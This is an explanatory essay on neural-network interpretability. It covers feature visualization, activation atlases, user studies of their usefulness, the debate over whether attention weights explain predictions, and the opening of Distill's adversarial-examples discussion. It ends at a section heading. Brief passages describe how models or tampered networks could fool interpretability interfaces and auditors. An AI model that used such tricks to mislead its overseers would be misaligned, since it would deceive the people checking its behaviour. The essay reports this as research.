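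This changes the path the search takes but not where the activation peaks. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also leads to different images. With all other regularization turned off, it still seemed to reduce noise.

### The diversity term and unit 55

A single optimized picture may show only one of the things that activate a neuron. The article therefore makes several pictures at once and rewards them for being different. For each picture, the program calculates a table called a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places:

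G_ij = Σ layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j], summed over all positions x, y

It then compares the tables of each pair of pictures *a* and *b* and adds this term to the objective:

C = − Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} (G_a · G_b) / (‖G_a‖ ‖G_b‖)

The fraction is 1 if the two tables have the same pattern and smaller if they differ. Suppose there are two channels and two positions. In picture A, both channels have an activation of 1 at the first position and 0 at the second, so all four entries in its table are 1. In picture B, each channel is active at a different position, so its table has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The fraction is 2 / (2 × √2) = 0.71. Each pair of pictures counts twice, so the term is −1.41, compared with −2 for two identical pictures. Because the program maximizes the total, the term favors pictures that differ.

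Unit 143 of layer 4a seems to respond mostly to fur texture, but a reader who saw only the simple picture, which has eyes and downward-curving edges, might conclude that it detects the tops of dogs' heads. The diverse pictures point to fur texture because some have no eyes and one has upward-curving edges. The training photographs broadly support this reading, and one of them shows a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur. However, the diversity term can add unrelated details, such as eyes, to make the pictures different.

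Unit 55 of layer 4e is a polysemantic neuron whose pictures mix cats, foxes and cars. More pictures led to a better label for unit 143, but for unit 55 they show that the neuron is the wrong thing to label. *Feature Visualization* concludes that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network, and then considers directions in activation space. Earlier studies disagreed about whether random directions are as meaningful as single neurons. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did. They wrote that they had "almost no clue" how to choose meaningful directions.

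### Joining pictures to decisions

Feature visualization shows what activates a neuron but not whether the neuron affected the network's answer. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a 2018 article by Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, combines it with attribution to show both.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" starts with the semantic dictionary, which lists the most active channels at a given position in a photograph and shows an optimized picture for each one instead of a number. At a position on a labrador's head, the reader might see pictures of a floppy ear, a snout and fur. Olah and colleagues preferred pictures to words because words lose detail. For example, InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to respond to ears of slightly different length and droopiness.

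The article then estimates how much each activation contributed to a class:

contribution = activation × ∂logit/∂activation

The formula is exact if every later step only adds up weighted inputs, as in the earlier example where the ear accounted for 6 of the labrador logit's 7 points. It is approximate if later neurons can switch off. For example, a later neuron might output ear + snout − 3, or zero if that is negative. With an ear activation of 3 and a snout activation of 1, it outputs 1. The formula attributes 3 to the ear and 1 to the snout, but removing either would lower the output by 1.

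In one figure, hovering over a position in a layer shows which classes it supports and which positions in other layers it is connected to, with all the channels at that position combined. Another figure treats each channel separately, so hovering over a floppy-ear channel shows where in the photograph it is active, and clicking on it leads to the channels in earlier layers that contributed most.

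A layer has too many activations to inspect this way. Matrix factorization approximates them with a few groups, each consisting of a map of positions and a mixture of channels. With six groups, the 196 positions and 832 channels of layer 4e require 6 × (196 + 832) = 6,168 numbers instead of 163,072. The program has to calculate new groups for each image.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" ends with a section on how far readers should trust its interfaces. In its view, no existing attribution method is quite right. It expresses fair confidence in attribution between adjacent layers, where the relationship is almost linear, and less in attribution all the way back to the pixels. It argues that a feature can be useful even if its detector sometimes misfires. It also warns that if developers train a model to look good in such an interface, the model might learn to fool them.

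### A map of a million activations

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) gives an overview of a whole layer, whereas semantic dictionaries explain one photograph at a time. Carter and colleagues ran one million training images through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They used the UMAP algorithm to place these activations on a plane, with similar ones close together. They then divided the plane into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and made a picture of each average.

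For these pictures they changed the objective so that direction counts for more than size. If *h* is the activation that an image produces and *v* is the target, they used

(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

which is h · v multiplied *n* times by the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose *v* has length 1. An *h* of length 1 in the same direction and an *h* of length 2 at an angle of 60 degrees both give h · v = 1. But with *n* = 1 the first scores 1 and the second 0.5, so the program prefers the one that points the right way.

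The atlas for layer 4c has a region of animal heads that shades into fur, then into legs, ground, beaches and water. Other regions contain text, fruit and people. The people have fairly uniform skin colour, which Carter and colleagues suspected reflects the training data. Comparing layers shows how concepts combine. In layer 4c, sand and water are in separate places that both support the label "sandbar", and in layer 5b they have merged.

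The atlas also led to a testable prediction. When the researchers compared the activations that support "grey whale" and "great white shark", they found one for the shark that seemed to respond both to a shark's teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. So they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

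Carter and colleagues tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 images. The patches produced the intended wrong label for about 2 in 5 images, or about 1 in 2 when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each image. This is better evidence than a convincing picture, because people used the atlas to predict the network's behaviour and those predictions could have failed. But the researchers selected the comparisons, tested only one network and said that many comparisons reveal no such patch.

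They also listed the atlas's limits. It shows only the activations that the sampled images produce, and its layout depends on the algorithm's settings and the grid size. Similar features appear in unrelated places in the atlases of different layers, which makes layers and models hard to compare. A smooth path across the map, from one piece of fruit to many, may not be smooth in the original activation space.

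### The Lucid notebooks as exercises

Google released its code as a library called Lucid, with notebooks that run in a web browser. Packt, a technology publisher, explained that readers could reproduce the pictures by opening a notebook and clicking a button, without installing anything. *Building Blocks* links notebooks to its diagrams, and the atlas article provides a notebook for finding new patches.

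The notebooks turn the articles into exercises. A student can make a picture of unit 143, switch off the random shifts and rotations, and see the noise return. Making the same picture with pixels and then with waves shows the effect of rescaling. With the patch notebook, a student can guess which object will make the network confuse two classes, then test the guess. These exercises teach more than the figures because students can try settings the articles don't show. The notebooks are outdated, however, because Lucid does not support version 2 of TensorFlow, the Google software it runs on.

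### Do the pictures help people predict activations?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the first careful test of the 2017 method in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw two photographs, one that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and one from the opposite extreme, and had to pick the strongly activating one, so guessing would give 50%. To help them choose, they were also shown reference images for the channel, which were either pictures made with the 2017 method or photographs from the dataset.

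In the main experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with the optimized pictures and 92% with photographs. They were close to chance with no reference images. Photographs also made them more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 participants, who scored 72% with optimized pictures and 91% with photographs. With only one reference image, the scores were about 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than laypeople, and results were much the same for channels the researchers had picked because they looked interpretable.

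The optimized pictures are therefore informative, but less so than the photographs they were supposed to improve on. One objection is that the test favored photographs, since participants had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that people want explanations of how networks handle real images. They also noted that they had deliberately made the test easy by using the most extreme photographs for each channel.

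The test did not directly address the main argument for optimization, which is that it separates causes from correlations. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a second task for that in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more. Someone who knows that a channel responds to dogs' eyes should expect covering the eyes to lower its activation.

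The study recruited 323 people online, and the analysis used 50 for each type of reference image. Participants with no reference images were right 60% of the time. Those shown optimized images scored about 67%, and those shown photographs, a mixture of both, or partly blurred photographs scored between 66% and 67%. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was visible gave 63%. The two lead researchers, who knew the task well, did only slightly better than the online participants.

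Optimized pictures thus gave no measurable advantage on the kind of question where the 2017 article predicted one. But the squares had a fixed size and shape and often could not cover exactly the part that mattered, so a finer task might still reveal a difference.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first task with nine networks and 767 units, and collected over 130,000 responses. The largest network had 89 million weights, about 13 times as many as InceptionV1. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and photographs were more helpful than optimized pictures for every network. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the optimized pictures, because researchers had developed the method mainly on InceptionV1.

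For two of the networks, the researchers also made the task slightly harder by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones that activated the unit more strongly than 99% of the others, or less strongly than 99% of them. Performance with optimized pictures fell almost to chance, and photographs also became much less helpful. People had learned something about the unit's strongest responses but little about the rest of its behaviour.

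### Can the pictures mislead?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether feature visualizations have to match a network's behaviour. They added units to InceptionV1 that changed what the visualizations showed but hardly affected how the network handled photographs, with accuracy falling only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could make the visualization of a unit that responded to feathers show a doughnut, or make units' visualizations show the Mona Lisa. In another network, they made the visualizations of all 512 units in a layer nearly identical without changing accuracy.

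Only someone who controls a network can tamper with it to produce misleading feature visualizations, so this result is weak evidence about untampered networks. The tampering matters for audits because a company could show an inspector pictures that hide what its model does.

Geirhos and colleagues made optimized pictures for the categories of an unaltered InceptionV1. They compared the network's activations for each picture with its activations for photographs of the same category. They scaled the similarity so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same category and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different categories. The score was close to 0 in the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Through most of its layers, the network therefore processes an optimized picture of a cat differently from a photograph of a cat.

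Some difference is expected because optimized pictures and photographs have different colours and textures. Photographs of one category also share things besides the object, such as the water around fireboats, which a good picture could leave out. Geirhos and colleagues accepted differences in low-level features but argued that a useful picture should still match photographs in the middle layers, where the 2017 article had reported detectors for parts of objects.

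Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing the inputs that produce a unit's highest and lowest activations does not guarantee that one can tell whether a new input's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. Suppose one unit has an activation of 1 for an optimized image and 0.9 for every photograph of a dog, while another has 1 for the same image and 0.1 for every dog photograph. Feature visualization produces the same picture for both. The theorem does not show that the pictures usually mislead, and photographs across a range of activations supply some of the missing information.

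### Better pictures and better tests

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that feature visualization alone would never give a fully satisfactory understanding. Supporters of the method have since mostly responded to criticism by improving it. MACO, a 2023 method, also works with waves, but *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) explains that it keeps their strengths fixed and adjusts only their positions (their phases), so it cannot add extra fine-grained noise. The covered-square task has become a test for new methods, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a version used to compare MACO with the 2017 method.

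*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until each channel has about the same distribution of activations as it has for real photographs, rather than maximizing the activation of a chosen neuron. It gives less weight to activations that do not affect that neuron, such as those for the grass behind an animal.

In the first test, ResNet50, a modern network, recognised the category in 21% of its own pictures made with the 2017 wave method, 29% of those made with MACO and 99.9% of those made with VITAL. A separate model gave the right label to 7% of the pictures from the 2017 method, 13% of MACO's and 67% of VITAL's, compared with 69% of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants' descriptions of VITAL's pictures were also closer to the correct label.

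These are large improvements, but VITAL relies on real photographs, so it may reintroduce the correlations that optimization was supposed to remove. The three-part user study compared methods of making pictures but did not test whether VITAL's pictures help people more than the photographs do. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) raises a related concern that the hand-made regularization in older methods may add biases from outside the network.

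Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) also criticized the tests in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They repeated the task from the 2023 study but replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60% for ResNet50 and 53.6% for another network, ViT-B/32, probably because they could rule out an answer by working out what the unit did not respond to. Measured from these baselines, ViT-B/32 is more interpretable than ResNet50, which reverses the original ranking. The correction does not obviously change the finding that photographs help more than optimized pictures, since both benefited equally from elimination.

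In the new test, Colin and colleagues showed participants a MACO picture, nine photographs and heatmaps of where a feature was active. Participants then either clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Using these features avoids the problem of neurons like unit 55.

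The researchers analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people. All four recent general-purpose models were harder to interpret than an older model of the same size trained only to classify images. On a scale where chance is 50, the older model scored 86 for locating features, and the others scored between 71 and 80. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest of these scores.

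### What a teacher can still use

The explanation of the algorithm is still sound, and none of these experiments contradicts what it says about how the gradient changes the image, why noise appears or what regularization does. *SALVE* (2025) applies much the same method, with random transformations and a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, to features from a sparse autoencoder. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) uses the same idea to make images that affect activity in the human visual cortex. InceptionV1 is the safest network for the exercises, because the settings work well on it and often fail on newer networks.

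The lesson of unit 55 is also sound and is a good introduction to why researchers turned from neurons to directions and sparse autoencoders. The figures in *Building Blocks* are useful for teaching how activations, pictures and attribution relate to each other, as long as students know that the attribution numbers are estimates.

The pictures do not establish what a neuron does. Geirhos and colleagues recommend them for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis, and advise researchers to combine them with other methods, including photographs. Distill's later work on curve detectors combined several kinds of evidence. In class, a teacher could show the simple picture of unit 143, ask students to write down a label, and then reveal the diverse pictures and the photographs, including the spoon. Students could then predict which new images will activate the unit and run them through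 the network. They should write their predictions down first, because participants in the 2026 study were often confident about features they had misread.

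## Attention diagrams and the dispute over what they explain, 2016 to 2026

Researchers developed feature visualization mainly on image networks. For language networks, the best-known picture is the attention diagram, which links words with lines that are thicker for larger attention weights. Many people learned how attention works from three sets of these diagrams. Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about whether the lines also explain a model's answers.

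### Three diagrams and what they suggest

Olah and Carter (2016) published *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* in Distill on 8 September 2016, nine months before the transformer appeared. Early translation networks had to compress a whole sentence into one vector. With attention, one network reads the sentence and keeps a vector for each word. A second network writes the translation, taking a new weighted average of those vectors before each word. Picking a single word would give training no gradient to follow, so the network focuses on every word at once, "just to different extents".

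The diagrams show which source words receive attention weight as the network produces each translated word, and which part of a photograph receives it for each word of the caption. The article introduces them by comparing the network to a person who pays special attention to the current word while translating. Readers will naturally conclude that the network wrote a word because of the highlighted part of the input.

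The attention diagram most students see is probably the one in Jay Alammar's blog post *The Illustrated Transformer* (2018). Courses at Stanford, Harvard and MIT have featured the post, and it has since become a book chapter. Its example is "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired". Lines run from "it" to the other words, and the heaviest end at "The" and "animal". Alammar asks whether "it" means the street or the animal, and explains that self-attention allows the model to associate "it" with "animal". A learner is likely to conclude that the model has worked out what the pronoun refers to.

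The next figure complicates this by showing one attention head that connects "it" mainly to "the animal" and another that connects the same word to "tired". Alammar concedes that the picture is harder to interpret with all eight heads drawn at once. The post also covers value vectors, but the line diagrams show only the weights.

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presented BertViz, a free tool that draws such diagrams for BERT and GPT-2, early transformer models from Google and OpenAI. One view shows the lines for chosen heads. Another shows every head as a thumbnail, or 384 thumbnails per input for the larger BERT. The third shows how the numbers in the query and key vectors combine to produce a weight. In one GPT-2 head, attention fades with distance, and the third view shows that the query vectors are nearly the same for every word. This suggests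 that the head responds to position and hardly at all to content.

Vig also gave GPT-2 the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by "She" or "He". In one head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse" and "He" attended more to "doctor". Vig took this as a sign that the model may encode gender bias and suggested that the tool could help locate its source. GPT-2's continuations fitted the same stereotype, but the example does not show that this head caused them.

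Vig's wording became more careful within two months. In April 2019, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* said that attention helps in interpreting "a model's decisions". The June paper no longer mentioned decisions and added that attention may have limited value for explaining individual predictions.

### Jain and Wallace's two tests

The new caveat cited *Attention is not Explanation*, in which Jain and Wallace (2019) examined the assumption that words with high attention weights are responsible for the output. As far as they knew, nobody had formally tested that assumption before.

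The main model in Jain and Wallace's "Attention is not Explanation" (2019) uses two LSTMs, which read a text in opposite directions and together produce one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Jain and Wallace trained such models on about eleven datasets, for tasks that included judging film reviews, sorting news by topic, recognising diabetes in hospital discharge summaries and answering questions, but they did not study transformers.

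The first test compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the output with respect to the word's input and the change in the output when the word is deleted (leave-one-out). Jain and Wallace compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the number of word pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four words form six pairs, so if two rankings differ only in the order of the middle two words, τ is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

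For film reviews, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, which means the two rankings agreed on about 68% of word pairs, compared with the 50% expected from unrelated rankings. For classifying posts as hockey or baseball, τ was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. On nearly every dataset, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTMs with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, τ rose to about 0.65 for film reviews.

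The second test changed the attention weights and kept everything else fixed. Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights at random, and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). One negative review contains the phrase "what a waste of time". The original weights emphasise "waste", and the model's output was 0.01, which means negative. The search found weights that emphasise "was" instead and give the same output.

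They found such alternatives for a significant number of texts. The main exception was texts about patients the model classed as diabetic, where a few words provided strong evidence and moving attention away from them changed the model's answer.

### How different weights give the same output

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Each word has a vector of two numbers, which represents the transformer's value vector.

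| Word | Vector | Weights A | Weights B |
|---|---|---|---|
| movie | (2, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| was | (−4, 0) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| waste | (−4, 0) | 0.8 | 0.1 |

With weights A, the first number of the average is 0.1×2 + 0.1×(−4) + 0.8×(−4) = −3.4, and the second is 0.1. Weights B give the same average. If the final layer applies the sigmoid function to the first number, both sets of weights produce a probability of 0.03 that the review is positive, but a heatmap would highlight "waste" for A and "was" for B.

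The two vectors can coincide because an LSTM carries information along the sentence. After the two LSTMs have processed the text from opposite ends, the vector for "was" can encode the review's complaint about a waste of time. The simple encoder's vector for "was" depends on that word alone, which probably explains why attention matched the other measures better with that encoder.

Different attention weights can produce the same output even when the word vectors differ. If the final layer scores three words −6, −3 and 0, putting all the weight on the middle word gives −3, and so does splitting it evenly between the other two. The average film review in the dataset has 179 words, so a great many different weightings can give the same result.

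### Removing weights and watching the decision

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test of attention. They asked only whether the weights rank the vectors reaching the attention layer by importance, not whether those vectors still correspond to the original words. They set one or more weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and ran the final layer again. For example, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.6 and 0.4 once the first is removed. Their models sorted Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews.

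In one set of models, the last attention layer assigns weights to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer. Removing the sentence with the highest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of cases, neither removal changed the model's decision. Serrano and Smith thought this was partly because several sentences in a text can support the same answer.

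They also removed items in order of attention weight until the decision changed, and compared this with other orders. Removing items in an order based on gradients usually changed the decision after fewer removals. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order beat the attention order on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it lost. In models with no encoder, where nothing mixes information between words, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance. This is milder than Jain and Wallace's title, and the data support it well, but only for text classifiers with one final attention layer of this type.

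### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's comparison of rankings but disputed their second test, which set the attention weights by hand, separately for each text. They argued that this cut the link between the weights and the rest of the network, because the component that produces the weights is trained together with the rest. Nobody had shown that a single trained model would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be the only one.

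Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four experiments on six of the same classification datasets. First, they trained models whose attention weights were always equal. On the two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score by at most 0.008. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. They dropped these datasets, since a model's attention cannot explain much if the model does just as well without it. Second, they retrained the ordinary model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary. On the diabetes dataset, the weights already varied a lot for patients without the disease, which makes the alternative weights there less remarkable.

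The third experiment tested whether the weights contain useful information. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a diagnostic model that processes each word without access to its neighbours, and supplied its weights from outside the model.

For the fourth, they trained an adversary, a complete model that learns to copy the original's predictions while using different weights. For each text it minimises

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

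The first term measures how much the adversary's predictions differ from the original's, the second measures how much their attention weights differ, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The table gives F1 scores for the four remaining datasets. SST is a set of sentences from film reviews.

| Dataset | Full model, learned weights | Full model, equal weights | Diagnostic model, equal weights | Diagnostic model, learned weights | Diagnostic model, adversary's weights |
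|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights helped the diagnostic model on all four datasets, so they contain some information about which words matter for the task. The adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four.

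On IMDb, one adversarial model matched the original model's F1 score with very different attention weights, at an average distance of 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that this should worry anyone who wants attention to provide the one true explanation, although the weights were harder to manipulate than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested.

The diagnostic model can also score poorly with weights that accurately describe the adversary. Suppose an adversary moves the information about "waste" into the vector for "was" and then attends to "was". Its weights correctly show where it gets its information, but they are useless to a model that processes "was" in isolation. A good score shows that the highlighted words are informative, but not that the original model relied on them.

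### Plausible and faithful explanations

Much of the disagreement is about what people want from an explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction. Alammar's figure is very plausible because people also connect "it" with the animal, but that agreement is not evidence that the figure is faithful.

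Their example of the danger is a judge who receives a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. The judge would believe that the model based its prediction on factors it did not use. In a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they called the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They argue that user studies do not settle the question either, and imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, though the highlights do not show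 how the model reasons.

They also thought researchers were wasting effort by using counterexamples to prove one method after another unfaithful. Any explanation simplifies, so a counterexample always exists. They wanted a graded measure that could establish whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. Such a measure would have suited the 2019 results, in which attention explained predictions well for diabetic patients and badly for hockey posts.

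### Scaling weights by the size of the value vector

Whatever one thinks of the 2019 experiments, a line diagram of a transformer leaves out half of the calculation. A head's output is a sum of vectors:

y = Σⱼ αⱼ f(xⱼ)

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring the length of the vector each token contributes, ‖αⱼf(xⱼ)‖, where αⱼ is the attention weight for token *j* and f(xⱼ) is that token's value vector after the head's output weights have transformed it. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a transformed vector of length 0.5 contributes a vector of length 0.4, while a token with a weight of 0.2 and a transformed vector of length 5 contributes a vector of length 1. In a line diagram, the first token's line would be four times as heavy, although the second token contributes more. Elhage and colleagues later built the same distinction, between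 which tokens a head attends to and what information it moves, into their account of transformers.

The correction matters most for tokens that carry little meaning. BERT places a marker between two passages of text, and many heads give this marker very large weights. Earlier researchers had found that changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found in 992 Wikipedia passages that the larger the weight on the marker, the shorter its vector tends to be (correlation −0.69). The short vector offsets the large weight, so the marker adds almost nothing to the head's output. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06, so their weights are less misleading.

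They also tried the measure on a German-to-English translation model, matching each English word to the German word with the largest value. Compared with matches made by people, the error rate in the best layer was 29.8% using weights and 25.0% using lengths. This is a fairly modest gain, and by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard it is evidence of plausibility, because people supplied the reference matches.

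Lengths don't show whether contributions cancel. For example, (3, 0) and (−3, 0) both have length 3 but add up to zero. Lengths also wouldn't settle the dispute over "was" and "waste", because their vectors were identical in the example above. Measuring lengths corrects what the diagram shows about one head, but it doesn't determine which words the model's final answer depends on.

### Where the debate stands in 2025 and 2026

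Researchers still disagree about whether attention explains a model's predictions, though fewer now treat this as a yes-or-no question. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists many proposed repairs to attention, and notes that Bastings and Filippova had questioned the need for them, since other methods for measuring a word's importance already existed. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) summarises a 2022 overview, which concluded that the usefulness of attention depends heavily on the task. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026) still calls the matter contested, and notes that the early studies mostly tested classifiers. Its experiments use models that write text, including GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2. The researchers redirect 16% to 24% of the attention, confirm that it has moved, and check whether the model's behaviour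 changes as predicted.

The most useful change is in how researchers define faithfulness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions. The explanation must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the model, and training must have prepared the model for that kind of intervention. The tolerance makes faithfulness a matter of degree. The second condition rules out tests like the one Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to, in which the model receives attention weights it would never have produced.

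Many current tests would have difficulty meeting that condition. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), researchers delete the sentences that a method rates most important and measure how far the probability of the original answer falls. Their method did best in every comparison on several Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. But a text with missing sentences may be unlike anything in the training data, which could account for part of the fall.

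Many researchers still read attention weights directly. *AttnTrace* (2025), which traces an answer back to malicious text in a model's input, starts from a baseline that averages a token's weight over all heads and layers and treats the result as its contribution to the answer. *Robustness is Important* (2025) found that Llama-3-8B spreads its attention unevenly over the examples in a prompt, and offered this as a "plausible explanation" for the model's sensitivity to their order. It is also plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, meaning that people find it convincing, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its output.

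*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested ten models on prompts in which a user states a belief in a false claim, asking each model whether the user believes it. The models attended more to the claim when they answered wrongly, and in nine of the ten the difference was statistically significant even after adjusting for the claim's length. This correlation is reliable, but it doesn't show that attention to the claim causes the mistakes. Some claims might both attract attention and be hard to answer about.

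Others try to solve the problem through training. *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025) describes attention visualization as unreliable and proposes a training penalty that confines attention to chosen blocks of text. It claims that the explanation then matches the mechanism exactly. Jacovi and Goldberg advised against trusting such claims without testing them, and attention diagrams still omit the value vectors.

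Teaching has changed least. *Attention*, an interactive explainer that was online in June 2026, lets readers tap a word to see its attention weights. The explainer opens with the example of a cat that sat on a mat "because it was tired" and states that a transformer recovers the link between "it" and the cat.

### Captioning an attention diagram

Teachers can keep using these diagrams, because they correctly show how attention weights are distributed. The problem is captions such as "The model knows that 'it' means the animal". A better caption for Alammar's figure would be: "Each line shows the share of attention that 'it' gives to another word, in one head of the top encoder layer, for this sentence. The lines do not show how much information the model takes from that word, or whether the translation depends on that information."

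The caption of an attention diagram should include how the author chose the head and the sentence, since a model with hundreds of heads will usually contain one whose pattern looks sensible. *AttentionViz* (2023), an interactive tool that plots queries and keys from many inputs together, makes it easier to check whether a pattern is typical.

Students can then test whether the translation depends on the attention from "it" to "animal", a claim the caption leaves out. In French, "it" becomes *il* if it refers to the animal and *elle* if it refers to the street. Students could change "tired" to "wide", so that "it" means the street, and see whether the lines and the French pronoun both change. Next they could restore "tired", set the weight from "it" to "animal" to zero in that head, rescale the other weights and translate again. If the pronoun is still *il*, the translation did not depend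 on that weight, although another head may be supplying the same information.

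## Distill's 2019 discussion article on adversarial examples

In August 2019, Distill published comments it had invited from researchers on a new paper about adversarial examples, together with the authors' replies. Adversarial examples are images altered so slightly that people see no difference but a network gives the wrong answer. A student can follow this dispute in one place, but to follow the dispute over attention, they have to find and read a series of separate papers.

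### The paper under discussion

Earlier work mostly treated adversarial examples as flaws caused by the large number of dimensions in an image or by accidents of the training data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argued instead that photographs contain patterns that predict the right label but that people cannot see and an attacker can easily change. A network trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that helps, including these.

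The paper defines a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. This is broader than a property that a network detects, since no network has to compute it. With two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every image:

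E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second. If the first average is 0.3 and the attacker can shift the feature by 0.5, the second average is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the feature points to the wrong class. A feature with a first average of 0.8 falls to 0.3 under the same attack and stays useful.

To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. For each photograph they chose a target class and adjusted the pixels until the network predicted that class, keeping the total change tiny, then labelled the altered image with the target class. A person might see a dog labelled "frog". They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. In one version they chose the target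 class at random, and in the other they followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog as a frog. They repeated the experiment on a reduced version of ImageNet, a larger set of photographs.

| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

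Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the stricter test, because a network that had learned what dogs look like to people would label every dog in the test set a frog. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come mostly from patterns the attack added, and those patterns must also occur in real photographs.

The paper also cites *Feature Visualization* as an example of interpretability methods that impose human expectations on explanations, and warns that such methods hide features the network relies on. If so, the penalties and random shifts that make optimized images readable also remove part of what the network responds to.

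### How Distill ran the discussion

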